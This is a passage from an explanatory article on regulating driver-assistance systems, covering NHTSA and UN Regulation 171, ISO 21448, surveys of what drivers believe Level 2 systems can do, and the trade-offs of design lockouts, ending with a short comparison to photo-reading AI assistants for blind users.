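American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating and seeking recalls. It sent Tesla detailed questions about visibility warnings 21 months after opening its investigation, whereas Regulation 171 requires a maker to explain such things before approval. State regulators and the courts have largely dealt with misleading product names, as in Tesla's dispute with California.

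Europe is worse at monitoring the cars once they are on the road. ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted driving, leaving it "driving blind" compared with the United States. Regulators rely heavily on what the maker declares when they approve a car in advance, and crash reports are one of the few ways to find out what the maker missed.

### Hazards without a broken part

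ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Traditional safety engineering deals with hazards from broken components. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions, such as low sun in a camera, that could trigger dangerous behaviour by exposing a weakness in the design. They then change the design, restrict where the function operates or improve the warnings, and test again. They also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The analysis includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, so makers have to account for drivers who mistake assistance for self-driving. In Tempe, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's movements, which didn't require a broken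 sensor. Regulation 171 also sets separate duties for boundaries and for failures, and requires measures against foreseeable misuse.

### What drivers think their cars can do

All these rules assume that drivers who receive the right information will understand their role. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports that the headline figures came from asking users whether they felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road. All three systems needed a driver's supervision to operate safely.

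The last two columns of the table come from a separate IIHS study, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable not watching | Hands on the wheel | If the driver steers a little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% | Not always required | Lane-centring stops |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% | Required | Lane-centring stops |
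| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% | Required | Lane-centring continues |

With about 200 users per system, the sampling error is at most about seven points either way, so chance can't explain Nissan's low figure. Requiring hands on the wheel can't be the whole explanation either, because Tesla required it too. The results fit the idea that drivers stay more involved when they share the steering with the car. But three systems are limited evidence for that, and Mueller and colleagues caution that the groups of owners also differ. People who want a car to drive itself may be more likely to buy a Tesla or a Cadillac.

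A driver who feels comfortable may know that the manual requires attention but have decided, after a year without trouble, that it is overcautious. About 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users said that their system had once switched off and would not reactivate, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022). Both systems lock out inattentive drivers, so many of these users had probably received a much blunter reminder than the manual's.

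*Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) reports on a survey of 4,000 car owners by MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power. When asked to choose the meaning of "self-driving" from seven descriptions, 55% of them picked one that fits driver assistance. This shows that the term misleads people, but someone who misuses it may still know how to supervise their own car.

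Newer surveys suggest that the information often doesn't reach drivers at all. In a 2025 survey by the British consultancy DG Cities, 40% of drivers weren't getting enough information about assistance systems when they bought a car, according to Auto Express' *Drivers baffled by in-car safety assistance systems*. People who buy used cars, rent or borrow may get even less. Most research has looked at owners of new cars, although used cars make up most American sales, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). A renter who knows one system well may also be wrong about the next, since nudging the wheel switches off lane-centring in a Tesla but not in a Nissan.

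Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 people working in transport, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. The survey measured opinion, and Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for it.

Asking drivers how well they understand automation doesn't show whether their understanding is correct. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) had people rate their own understanding on a five-point scale, then analysed only licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding. Such a scale can't identify drivers who are confident but wrong, and they are the most likely to stop watching the road. A better test would show drivers a scene, ask what their car would do, and compare their answers with what the car does.

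### Whether better information helps

In an AAA Foundation experiment described by Autonomous Vehicle International, subtle changes in the tone and emphasis of a short introduction to a driver-assistance system significantly altered what the 90 participants thought it could do. Material that stressed convenience and played down limits raised their expectations. This supports the ban on misleading descriptions. It is weaker evidence that accurate descriptions make people drive more safely, because expectations measured just after reading may not last through months of uneventful driving.

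Training could do more than a leaflet, but drivers have to be willing to take it. *UN Regulation No 171* mentions the possibility of training and reassessing drivers but requires neither. Virginia Tech's *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) is a pilot study to develop training "that drivers will use". The effects of training also fade, so it needs repeating, as the inspector general recommended for Kenwood.

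Information that people receive while making a decision may help more, as it did in the puzzle experiment. For example, a car could display the vehicles it has detected, so that a driver who sees a lorry ahead but not on the screen knows to brake. However, the driver has to look away from the road to check the screen.

Written limits are more useful to organisations than to individuals. A pest-control firm that reads "unreliable in low light" can buy lamps or have someone inspect every night photograph. A driver who reads the same warning has to remember it months later, while driving at high speed, and judge whether the light is low enough to affect the camera.

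### Restricting use by design

A maker can stop the system from working outside its ODD instead of relying on drivers to stay within it. The NTSB recommended this in 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, but the driver could still switch it on there. Tesla later argued that such limits don't suit driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

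The argument has some merit, because the driver can see things the car can't detect. But it assumes that drivers understand the system accurately, and many appear not to. A motorway-only system that won't turn on in a town protects even a renter who has never read the manual.

How well a restriction works depends on whether the car can detect when it applies. A map and satellite positioning make it fairly easy to restrict a system to certain roads. Restricting its use in fog is harder because the car has to detect the fog. To take invented figures, suppose drivers would otherwise use the system on 1,000 trips in thick fog and 100,000 in clear weather. A notice persuades one driver in five not to use it in fog. An automatic lockout blocks it on 80% of the foggy trips, but also on 1% of the clear ones.

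| Measure | Foggy trips with the system on | Clear trips wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Notice | 800 | 0 |
| Lockout | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both | 160 | 1,000 |

The lockout prevents far more misuse than the notice, but most of the trips it blocks are in clear weather. Drivers would find this infuriating, and some would look for ways around it. If the system makes driving safer in clear weather, wrongly blocking it on those trips also makes them less safe. A lockout that takes effect mid-trip also forces the driver to take over, which is dangerous if they aren't ready.

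Another objection is cost, since detailed maps need constant updating and cameras that watch the driver add to the price of every car. A maker that restricts its system may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so a rule that applies to every maker is easier to accept than a voluntary limit. When IIHS announced ratings for safeguards on partial automation, no system on the market met all its criteria.

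Restricting where a system can be used doesn't necessarily improve drivers' understanding of it either. General Motors allows Super Cruise only on roads it has mapped, and its users were the most comfortable with not watching the road. Their confidence is less dangerous on a mapped motorway than it would be in a town, but when a system works well within its limits, drivers have little reason to expect the rare case it can't handle.

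Those rare cases are the hardest to handle, because nobody can list them in advance. The Tempe crash, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, happened within Uber's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for. Makers can exclude fog, towns or high speeds from the ODD, but excluding every road where someone might cross with a bicycle would rule out most roads.

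VLMs that answer questions about any photograph have even vaguer limits. A developer could make an assistant refuse blurred pictures, which would prevent some errors, and users would lose little if the app also explained how to take a better photograph. Refusing all medicine labels would protect users from a wrong dose, but many blind people rely on these assistants to read such labels. Neither rule would prevent errors on clear photographs of objects in unexpected places, such as an accordion in a kitchen.
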